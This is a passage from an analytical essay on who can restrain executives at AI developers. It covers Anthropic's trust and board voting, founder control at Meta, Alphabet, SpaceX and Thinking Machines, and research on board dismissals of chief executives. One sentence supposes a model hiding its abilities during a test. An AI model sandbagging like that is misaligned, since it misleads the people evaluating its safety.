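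The trust nominates the seventh director. According to the same report, that person can join or be removed from the board only with the consent of its nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The registration statement is consistent with such an exception, because its cover gives the trust authority over Class T directors "generally". Financial Express describes a simpler arrangement, in which the trust can elect and remove the whole majority.

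Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a controlled company. Anthropic has used the exemption to give her a say in choosing the director who may decide whether her brother keeps his job.

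If the seventh director agrees with the trust's other three, they can dismiss Amodei by four votes to three. If the seventh sides with the founders, the trust will lose every contested vote, however often it replaces its three directors. If the seat is empty, a three-to-three tie also leaves Amodei in place, so the committee could keep him there by rejecting every nominee. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that one of the seven seats was vacant, but did not say which.

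The consent rule could also work against the founders. They have no vote of their own to remove a Class T director, so a seventh director who turned against them might be hard to oust. Because a board ordinarily chooses the members of its committees, four directors who sided with the trust could replace Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, unless the charter or bylaws protect her place. The trust is therefore much stronger if it already has the seventh director's support when a dispute begins than if it has to fill the seat during one.

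Even so, this arrangement is weaker than the one Anthropic described in 2023. Morley and colleagues wrote then that the trustees would elect three of five directors, a majority, and mentioned no committee whose consent they would need. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". If the report about the seventh seat is accurate, he is right, and the trust controls three votes and strongly influences a fourth.

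### Who can change or end the trust?

Trustees will find it hard to oppose founders who can abolish their trust. In 2023, Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make a major change to the powers of Anthropic's trust. The trustees could agree on the change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make the change without the trustees.

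Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and made the required supermajority rise as the trust gained power. A failsafe is reasonable because trustees choose their own successors, so no one else could replace them if they became incompetent or pursued some cause of their own. But a supermajority could also use it against good trustees.

In June, Fortune (2026) called this route a "kill switch" in a report on an academic paper that nonetheless favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's. OpenAI's investors have no comparable power to end the Foundation's control.

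The number of votes needed to change the trust is less certain. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, from November 2025 the charter let stockholders change it either with 85 per cent of all the voting power or by a route based on 75 per cent of the voting common stock held by founders. The second route has attracted less attention but may have mattered more. The founders own almost equal amounts, so on their September holdings any five had about 72 per cent and six would have had to agree. If that route needed no one else's consent, the trust already depended on the founders' continued consent before the listing.

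The 85 per cent figure may not apply under the new charter. The listing introduced Classes E and F, and Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't say what they are. The old figure still helps to show how much the introduction of Class F changed.

Suppose a rule still required 85 per cent of all votes and counted Class F. The founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9, which is about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. Their own shares would supply a little over a tenth of the Class A votes, and perhaps more, depending on how much of the company's stock is non-voting Class N. They would need the rest, somewhat less than 60 per cent of all Class A votes, from employees and outside investors. Holders of just over 30 per cent of the Class A votes could block them.

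Investors could not end the trust under such a rule without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 per cent of the vote. Before the listing they might have been able to, since founders with a tenth of the company's stock could not have blocked an 85 per cent vote by themselves unless about a third of the stock was non-voting. Class F therefore protects the trust from investors acting alone, but makes its survival depend much more on the founders.

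The final terms seem to involve the employees as well. Business Standard, relaying a report by The Information, described their special stock, which became Class E, as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement by a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". If this reading is right, enough founders and a sufficient staff vote could do so without the support of the trustees or outside investors.

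Giving employees this role has some merit. They know more about Anthropic's models than public shareholders do, and many could find work elsewhere if they thought the founders were behaving recklessly. Class E also gives them votes that do not depend on how many shares they own. A founder who wanted to abolish the trust to release a dangerous model would have to persuade the employees who built that model.

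But employees may not be a reliable check in a dispute over the chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the directors in 2023, when many of them had a share sale at stake. Anthropic's employees work for its founders, and many will own stock whose price could fall sharply if the trustees removed Amodei. If they sided with the founders, Class E could let them prevail through a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.

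According to The Standard, if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protects the trust against outsiders but would do little against the founders, who say they share the mission and could claim to be serving it when they overruled the trustees.

### The trustees and their expertise

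Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust and is the only one of its first five trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. Lichtenberg reported that the fifth seat was empty.

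The trustees are accomplished people whose reputations don't depend on Anthropic, so they would be hard to dismiss if they criticised Amodei in public. Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for his work on banks and financial crises, which is relevant to a company whose failures could harm people who never dealt with it. When he joined, he told Anthropic that how AI turns out will depend partly on the institutions built around it.

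None of the four trustees, however, is known mainly for research on AI safety. The original trustees included one such researcher, Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, so a safety researcher would be an obvious choice for the empty seat.

Critics raise the same objection to the directors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the argument that Anthropic's governance is weak, opaque and open to investor influence, and that at least one director appointed by the trust has shown no interest in extreme risks. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

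The complaint about investors is out of date because Class F has removed most of their influence. The complaint about expertise is stronger. A director without a technical background can ask good questions but may have to rely on the founders to judge the answers, and several of the founders are leading AI researchers. Amodei would know far more than the people deciding whether to overrule him on a question such as whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

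Narasimhan's experience partly answers the objection. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where companies must prove a product's safety before they sell it. He and Liddell are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, so the founders have no seat on it. The Standard names the committee's members but does not mention any power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has. Without that power, the two directors could warn the board but would need two more votes to stop a release.

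Critics have also long complained that Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, which left outsiders to rely on summaries by the company and its lawyers. The prospectus discloses much of the missing information, including the founders' voting rules. Gadinis expects the listing to bring more, since investors will ask questions and the company will want their confidence. But investors mostly ask about risks to the share price and may never ask about the trustees' private advice.

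### What the trust has influenced

The trust has appointed four directors, which is the only use of its legal power that the public can verify. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or made the founders abandon something they were determined to do.

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If so, they were involved in a safety decision before the model reached the public, and not only in choosing directors. But Amodei may have already wanted a limited release, in which case the advice didn't change his decision. The advice would be much better evidence of the trust's influence if Anthropic disclosed what management first proposed and what changed afterwards.

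The trust's role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, shows the limits of consultation. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board was to approve changes in consultation with the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its clearest commitment to stop, a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The trustees may have agreed that the promise was unworkable while competitors continued development. They may also have objected and been overruled, since they had no veto and their appointees did not become a majority of the board until two months later.

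The trustees gained better access to information in 2026. They receive regular safety briefings, and they can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. An outside review is particularly useful to trustees with little technical background, because it gives them a judgement of the risk that does not come from the founders. It is most useful if the trustees request it before a release and the reviewers can see what Anthropic's own researchers see.

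### Could the trust make a dismissal hold?

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. That assurance was easy to give because the trust had not yet appointed any directors. It is also awkward for a company that wants the public to see the trust as a real check, because a board can't provide that check if it can never dismiss its chief executive over safety.

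If the trust's three directors and the seventh director voted to dismiss Amodei today, they would be in a better financial position than OpenAI's directors were. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it would not need to raise money within weeks of losing its chief executive. The directors could also appoint a successor from among the other founders, whom the staff already know. Some of the founders might even support the dismissal, and only four of them would be needed to direct Class F.

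If the directors dismissed Amodei as chief executive and the founders stayed united, the directors would be in a very difficult position. His fellow founders could keep him on the board, because their votes fill three of its seats. He would also keep his vote in Founder LLC unless the eligibility rules excluded him. The founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. They could also leave together, as they left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and take many of the staff with them.

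Amazon and Google could add to the pressure even though their Class N shares carry no votes. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI when it offered jobs to the whole staff. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than the cash it has. A board that had lost the founders and much of the staff would still owe that money and would need its suppliers to be patient.

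The trustees' best chance would therefore be to divide the founders before the board voted. They would need evidence that could persuade at least some of the seven that Amodei was endangering the company's founding mission. If four agreed, the trustees would have Class F support. Without any founders behind them, they could lose control of the company even after winning the board vote, as OpenAI's directors did.

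## What checks remain where a founder or a parent company holds the votes?

Anthropic's trust can elect at least some directors without the founders' votes. Nobody has a similar power at Meta, at Google's parent company Alphabet, or at SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026. The directors of Meta and Alphabet can lawfully dismiss the chief executive, but the founders can then replace the directors. At SpaceX, nobody can remove Musk without his own vote. The remaining checks are persuasion by directors, pressure from staff, and intervention by regulators and courts.

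### Why directors cannot outlast a controlling shareholder

Seven of Meta's 12 directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, to stop him from releasing a model, because its executives serve at the board's discretion. But Zuckerberg holds 60.8 per cent of the shareholders' votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The directors stand for election every year, so he could replace all seven at the next annual meeting, and the new board could reappoint him. He might not have to wait that long, because a majority holder can remove directors who are elected annually in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids this.

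OpenAI's directors gave way to staff and investors in 2023, even though nobody could vote them out. If Meta's directors opposed Zuckerberg, he could vote them out. Until he did, they could stop a release and make him explain publicly why he was replacing them. But directors who expect to be removed have little reason to start a dispute, and may settle for advising him.

Meta's charter would give directors staggered three-year terms if its Class B shares, nearly all of which Zuckerberg controls, fell below half of the total votes. Directors would therefore get more secure seats only after he had lost voting control, so the provision doesn't protect them from him while he still has it.

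Meta is a controlled company, yet it counts 11 of its 12 directors as independent. Several of them run companies that buy advertising from Meta, and in 2025 Meta acquired an AI start-up partly owned by director Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019.

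Meta's board decided that none of the directors' business ties interfered with their judgement. Buying advertisements on standard terms is a weak reason to doubt a director's judgement. Zuckerberg's power over their seats is a much stronger reason, and it applies equally to directors with no business ties.

### Who holds the votes

Each of Meta's Class B shares carries ten votes, which gives Zuckerberg a majority of the votes with about 13.5 per cent of the company's stock. In 2026, some investors proposed ending this arrangement. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the arrangement lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

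Meta's shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026). Zuckerberg could have defeated every proposal alone, so the result is weak evidence of what the other shareholders wanted. One proposal would have required Meta to publish the results for each class of shares separately, and the board opposed that too.

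Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, share control of the company. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page with 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin with 25.3 per cent. Together they have 52.7 per cent and can replace any director, with or without cause.

However, neither Page nor Brin is Alphabet's chief executive. Sundar Pichai holds that post and has less than 1 per cent of the votes. The board could therefore dismiss him without shareholders reversing the decision, if the founders agreed with it. If the founders disagreed with each other, the other shareholders could decide the matter. The board would be as weak as Meta's only if Page and Brin both wanted to do something the directors opposed.

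Musk has the most secure position. He controlled roughly 85 per cent of SpaceX's votes when it filed to list its shares in 2026, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Class B shareholders have the right to elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's amended registration statement, the *S-1/A*. Musk owns about 94 per cent of that class, so he could still choose most of the directors even if new share issues reduced him to a minority of the overall vote.

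SpaceX also told investors that only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chair (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Fortune (2026) pointed out that Musk would have to vote against himself to be removed. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that such a provision is uncommon, because controlling shareholders usually leave the dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the board. If SpaceX's founding documents match this description, its directors, unlike Meta's, lack the legal authority to dismiss their chief executive even briefly.

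Before SpaceX's listing, public pension officials Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chair of a nine-person board that need not have an independent majority. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that Musk's extra votes have no expiry date.

### What the board committees have to oversee

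Meta comes closest to a written duty over AI safety. Its audit and privacy committee of three independent directors oversees "product compliance", which includes cybersecurity and generative AI. A separate risk and strategy committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Neither committee's description includes catastrophic risks or a power to halt a model. Compliance is also a narrow standard for frontier AI, because a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

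Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It has full access to the company's records, facilities and employees, more access than many boards give a committee. But its members are the same three people who sit on the audit committee, and it met once in 2025.

A group of shareholders led by a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. They argued that the company had weakened its rules in October 2025 by removing civil and human rights from two committees' charters. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, saying that the full board already discusses AI regularly and that broad charters let committees respond to new risks.

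The argument for flexibility is reasonable, and a full board has more authority than a committee. But if no charter names AI safety, no particular director has failed when a warning goes unread. Page and Brin together had enough votes to defeat the proposal.

It is less clear whether any SpaceX committee has a written duty over AI safety. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026 after making these filings, so their committees may have gained new duties, though the members will still serve only as long as the founders want them to.

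A regulator's order can partly change this. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook, as Meta was then called, to create an independent privacy committee and allowed only a supermajority of the board to dismiss its members. The order still applies. Committee members must meet its independence requirements, and only another committee of independent directors can recommend appointing or removing them. The order limits Zuckerberg in a way that Meta's other shareholders could not have achieved by voting, but he still decides who is elected to the board, and the order protects privacy rather than safety from dangerous models.

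### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When a parent company owns an AI developer outright, the developer's leaders may want a check that they lack the power to create. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling the London laboratory to Google in 2014. Google never published the names of the board's members.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more autonomy. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

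DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google owned it and paid for its research. Its leaders could have resigned, but they would have had to leave their models and computers behind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. The merger tied the lab even more closely to Google's products.

Google's attempt at outside advice lasted only nine days. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to discuss the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. On 4 April, Google told Vox that it was dissolving the council.

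The council could only have given advice, so closing it removed no real power over Google's executives. The episode is evidence of how easily a company can close a body that exists only because the company chooses to have it. It also shows that staff can force a change at a company whose founders hold most of the votes, though here they used that influence against an oversight body.

Google now relies on internal councils. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses the risks of very capable AI and recommends safeguards. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which was co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility. Google also has a company-wide Trust and Compliance Council, and Alphabet's proxy statement names Kent Walker, its chief legal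 officer, as a co-chair.

These councils probably understand the models far better than Alphabet's directors do, and they can act before a release. But their members are employees who ultimately report to Hassabis or Pichai. They can help a chief executive who wants to be careful. If he overruled them, they would need Alphabet's board or its founders to back them.

### Purposes and votes at xAI and Thinking Machines

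Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had dropped this status by 9 May 2024. Musk was by then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. xAI had not announced the change, so outsiders learned of it more than a year later.

xAI's move to drop its benefit corporation status shows that such a mandate offers little protection when the person it should restrain also controls the votes needed to remove it. xAI had no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation that could refuse consent. The change does not prove that xAI became less careful, since a benefit corporation's directors have wide discretion anyway.

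Mira Murati, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation. The Information reported that year that her vote on its board equals all the other directors' votes plus one, which would let her outvote them combined. It also reported that the founders' shares carry 100 times the usual votes, and that the other founders had let Murati vote theirs.

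If the report is accurate, Murati cannot lose a board vote decided by simple majority. Zuckerberg would have to replace directors who opposed him, but she could outvote them immediately. Murati had watched OpenAI's directors dismiss a chief executive and then lose control of the company, so she had reason to want protection from both a hostile board and investors.

Her voting control did not stop staff from leaving, however. In January 2026 she parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him and two of his colleagues. Researchers with offers elsewhere can put pressure on a founder whom no director can outvote, but, as at OpenAI in 2023, nothing ensures that they will use that pressure in favour of safety.

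### How a court tested Tesla's independent directors

Courts sometimes examine whether directors described as "independent" really are. The best-known recent example is *Tornetta v. Musk*, a Delaware lawsuit over the pay package, worth up to about $56 billion, that Tesla's board gave Musk in 2018. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, argued that Musk had controlled the process and that the directors had not truly bargained with him.

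Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick agreed on 30 January 2024. Musk owned only 21.9 per cent of Tesla, but she found that he controlled this transaction through his shareholding, his status as a "superstar CEO" and his ties to the people negotiating for Tesla. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known him for 15 years. Antonio Gracias, another member, had done business with him for over 20 years and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Tesla's general counsel, who worked on the deal, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

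McCormick also found little sign of real negotiation over the size of the award, and she held that Tesla had misled shareholders by describing key directors as independent. The shareholders' approval therefore did not count as informed, so the defendants had to prove that the deal was entirely fair. They failed, and she cancelled the package. Tesla's shareholders approved it again that June, but in December she refused to change her ruling.

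The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 and awarded Tornetta one dollar in damages. It held that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy because doing so left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The court did not overturn McCormick's findings about the directors' ties, so the case remains a useful example of how a judge can test a board's independence.

Such a case would now be harder to win. In March 2025 Delaware changed its law so that courts presume a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship to overcome that presumption. The amendments also introduced the one-third threshold for treating a stockholder who cannot elect most of the board as controlling, and Musk's 21.9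 per cent would not have met it.

SpaceX has made lawsuits harder still. Mint reports that a provision allowed by Texas law bars suits by shareholders who together own less than 3 per cent of the stock, or about $45 billion of shares at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. A shareholder with only nine shares, as Tornetta had, could not sue alone under that rule.

Even under the old law, *Tornetta* offered little help in challenging a board's safety decisions. McCormick examined the directors' friendships because Musk stood to gain personally from a contract with the company. A decision to release a model does not usually involve such a contract, so a judge would normally apply the business judgment rule and might never examine the directors' friendships with the chief executive.

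### The case for secure founder control

Some founders argue that safety depends on their being hard to remove. A chief executive whom investors can fire may release a model early to keep his job, while one with a majority of the votes can accept a delay. Anthropic defends its founders' Class F share on similar grounds. Musk said in 2025 that he needed more votes at Tesla to feel comfortable developing AI there, because he feared activist investors would take over.

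The first part of the argument is sound. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18 per cent of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion, and Zuckerberg has kept funding it through years of heavy losses. A founder with control this secure could also pay for a long safety delay, but the same control would let him ignore directors who wanted one.

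Musk has enough control over SpaceX to prevent his own removal. He has warned against having that much control at Tesla, saying on an earnings call in July 2025 that his control there should not be so great "that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", Mint reported.

In 2026 founders with secure control used it in different ways. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. This supports the argument that a founder with secure control can accept a delay without fearing for his job. The evidence is limited, because he gave this account while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and he had an interest in showing that companies could restrain themselves. It is also unclear how much the delay cost Meta or whether any director had asked for it.

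Musk's security from shareholders, however, did not make him cautious that year. No shareholder could have forced him to release the image feature in xAI's chatbot Grok or to keep it running. In January, users were making sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of apparent children. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying customers, and restricted it further after regulators in several countries intervened. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that Musk had long resisted tighter limits on Grok. The regulators were a more effective check than anyone inside the company is known to have been.

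Altman has no controlling block of votes at OpenAI, yet the company paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same months that Zuckerberg was describing his delay. A chief executive evidently does not need a founder's voting power to hold a model back. Secure control removes one of a founder's reasons to rush, but competition and his own ambition remain, and no director can overrule him if he decides to rush.

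## Have independent directors and nonprofit owners restrained executives in other industries?

Boards of large American companies dismiss only about 2 or 3 per cent of their chief executives each year, usually after poor returns for shareholders. They act more readily when the chief executive had little part in choosing the directors. Charities and foundations that control companies have also replaced executives and most of a board, as at Novo Nordisk in 2025 and Hershey in 2007, but these owners too were unhappy with commercial results. Ben & Jerry's had a board meant to defend a social mission against its parent company, but the directors who led that fight had lost their seats by the start of 2026.

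### Do independent directors dismiss more readily?

Economists usually judge how well a board supervises a chief executive by measuring how much more likely the executive is to leave after bad results than after good ones. If the difference is tiny, the directors are probably supervising very little.

*Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) applied this test to 367 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 1974 and 1983. It counted directors as outsiders if they neither worked for the company nor had extensive dealings with it or its senior managers. Poor results raised the chance that the chief executive would leave more at companies where outsiders held over 60 per cent of board seats than where they held under 40 per cent.

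However, this early research found that company performance had only a modest effect on whether chief executives lost their jobs. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) reviewed several of these studies, including Weisbach's. In these studies, a chief executive whose company was among the worst-performing tenth was only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to lose the job in a given year than one whose company was in the best tenth.

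Weisbach's comparison also does not show that outside directors cause closer supervision. Outsiders who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already supervise closely. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs companies that were forced to change their boards.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the stock exchanges issued rules in 2003 that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to leave nominations, executive pay and auditing to independent directors alone. To test the effects of these rules, Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. They matched companies that fell short of a rule in 2001 with similar ones that already met it, and compared how each group changed. If public anger after Enron made all boards stricter, it would have affected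 both groups, so the difference between them should reflect the rules.

Guo and Masulis calculated how much a chief executive's yearly chance of dismissal rises when the company's share returns fall from the top quarter of the sample to the bottom quarter. Before new rules required a majority of independent directors, the increase was 1.5 percentage points at companies without one. After the rules took effect, the increase grew by 2.4 points more at these companies than at those that had complied all along.

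An independent nominating committee had a separate effect of about 2 points, and it mattered even where most directors were already independent. The gain was larger at companies where the chief executive had sat on that committee. Independent pay and audit committees made no detectable difference.

This study is the best evidence that independence causes closer supervision, and it supports the worry about Anthropic's nominating committee, which includes the chief executive's sister. But the exchanges exempted controlled companies such as Meta and Anthropic from these rules, so the study cannot show whether independent nominations would matter much at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

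### Directors appointed under the sitting chief executive

A director can meet every test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) defines directors as "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office. From 1996 to 2010, these directors made up an average of 47 per cent of each board in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies.

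They then estimated how far co-option weakened the link between poor share returns and dismissal, allowing for fixed differences between companies. The link weakened by almost two-thirds when the share of directors who had joined under the sitting chief executive rose by one standard deviation, from 47 to about 79 per cent, or from about five to eight directors on a board of ten. When the whole board had joined under the sitting chief executive, returns had almost no bearing on dismissal.

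Independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive arrived supervised most closely. Independent directors who joined later behaved much like co-opted insiders. Once Coles and colleagues accounted for co-option, the share of independent directors, which is the usual measure, made no significant difference.

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed and everyone older as retired. This rule is a weakness because co-option rises with tenure, and long-serving chief executives tend to be old. Jenter and Lewellen found that such rules make dismissals seem less common as tenure rises, because they count older chief executives who left after bad results as retired. Coles and colleagues got similar results after removing the part of co-option that tenure explains, which partly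 answers this objection but does not fix the age rule.

Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Guo and Masulis's findings. The 2003 rules brought in many new independent directors, all of whom counted as co-opted, yet supervision became stricter. One possible explanation is that the date of appointment is a proxy for the chief executive's influence over who gets appointed, which the rules reduced by taking nominations away from management.

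The distinction matters at AI developers. Apart from Altman himself, Adam D'Angelo is the only OpenAI director who was on the board before Altman's return in 2023, so the simple count classes the board as almost entirely co-opted. It also classes all four directors appointed by Anthropic's trust as co-opted, although the trustees chose them, not Dario Amodei. A high count is a reason to check who selected each director, but it doesn't show that the chief executive did.

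Replacing the chief executive does not leave the existing board intact either. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, a study of companies from 1918 to 2011, found that about a third of the board changes when a new chief executive arrives. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* linked boards friendly to the chief executive with more innovation, apparently because chief executives who worry less about losing their jobs take more risks with research. Shareholders may welcome those risks, but a safety committee exists partly to slow research that is too risky.

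### Why boards so seldom dismiss

Boards may dismiss few chief executives because most deserve to stay, so a low rate of dismissal does not prove that boards are weak. Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the Wharton School, tried to work out how many chief executives boards should dismiss. In his model, a board learns about a chief executive's ability from profits and other signals, and dismisses him once its estimate is low enough that a replacement is worth the cost. Taylor then asked how high that cost would have to be for the model to produce the actual rate of dismissal.

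Large American companies dismissed about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. According to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), an account of Taylor's study, boards behaved as if a dismissal cost the company $1.3 billion. Severance, recruitment and disruption explained about $300 million of this. Taylor attributed the other $1 billion to personal burdens on directors that shareholders don't share, such as the stress of the fight or the loss of an ally. His model predicted that boards would dismiss 13 per cent of chief executives a year without those burdens.

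The billion-dollar figure is inferred from a model, and nobody observed directors weighing such a sum. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) gives a more cautious figure in its summary, putting the total cost at $200 million or more. Taylor also warned that the model does not show whether shareholders would gain overall from less forgiving boards, because they might accept some job security for a chief executive in order to attract a talented one.

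Among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, the hidden cost was close to zero. Taylor suggested that directors of famous companies care more about their public reputations. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose directors are under intense scrutiny, but the finding concerns only directors' willingness to act for shareholders.

Directors have a personal reason to avoid dismissing a chief executive, because they may lose their own seats. Swiss researchers who studied the S&P 1500 found that directors involved in forcing out a chief executive typically lost board seats within five years, mostly at the same company (Board Agenda, *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career*, 2025). After the board of the computer maker HP removed Mark Hurd over ethics violations in 2010, his successor, with the help of a new chair, asked directors to volunteer their resignations, according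 to Bloxham's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left OpenAI's board within days of dismissing Altman.

Jenter and Lewellen think boards are more active than the dismissal rate implies, because many "retirements" are actually dismissals or otherwise follow bad results. They examined 2,727 departures of chief executives from American companies between 1993 and 2011, without trying to classify any as forced. About 8 per cent of chief executives left each year at companies in the best-performing tenth, presumably for reasons such as age. In the worst tenth, about 18 per cent left, and Jenter and Lewellen attributed the extra departures to performance.

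On average, 11.7 per cent of chief executives left each year, and by this method bad performance explained 4.4 percentage points of that, or 38 per cent of departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, put the share at 55 per cent. Earlier studies had typically classed between 13 and 21 per cent of departures as forced. Both sets of figures can be right, because a chief executive who quits after a bad year counts as a performance-related departure but not as a forced one.

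Jenter and Lewellen found high rates of such departures among founders as well, so being a founder does not by itself protect a chief executive from removal. Uber's investors, for example, pressured Travis Kalanick into resigning. The finding is less reassuring where the founder holds a majority of the votes, as at Meta.

### What share returns leave out

All these studies measure whether boards protect shareholders' money. None measures injuries, pollution or other harm to people outside the company, and none tests whether independent directors stop a chief executive who is making shareholders richer by endangering others. Dismissing such a chief executive would not count in a board's favor in these studies, because the dismissal would follow good returns.

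Jenter and Lewellen also looked at companies caught in corporate misconduct. They found many more chief executive departures linked to poor performance, but no increase in departures unrelated to it. A scandal seems to make directors less patient with a chief executive who is already disappointing them, while one who delivers excellent returns may survive it. Scandals often damage returns too, so the effects of misconduct and poor performance are hard to separate, but the pattern gives little reason to expect directors to punish misconduct for its own sake.

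Boards do dismiss chief executives over conduct, but rarely. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), from the newsletter exechange, which scores departures by its own method, classed 39.8 per cent of that year's departures as forced. But it found that only about 1.6 per cent of departing chief executives at companies in the broad Russell 3000 index had been ousted amid misconduct allegations. Altman's removal, which came while OpenAI's value was rising fast, belongs in this small group.

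Directors also respond strongly to numbers that everyone can see. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports that chief executives were about half as likely to be dismissed when their company's yearly return was just above zero as when it was just below, though so small a difference is almost no evidence of their ability. No equivalent figure exists for the danger of an AI model, so directors who want to act on safety have to persuade others with evidence that is far easier to dispute.

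### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the chief executive and the board

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. A charity, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls it through a holding company with about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation likewise controls OpenAI Group with a minority of the shares.

On 16 May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. Its shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly took customers from it. The decision followed talks between the board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run the company until 2016. Sørensen became an observer on the board. In August Mike Doustdar, who had led the company's international business, took over as chief executive.

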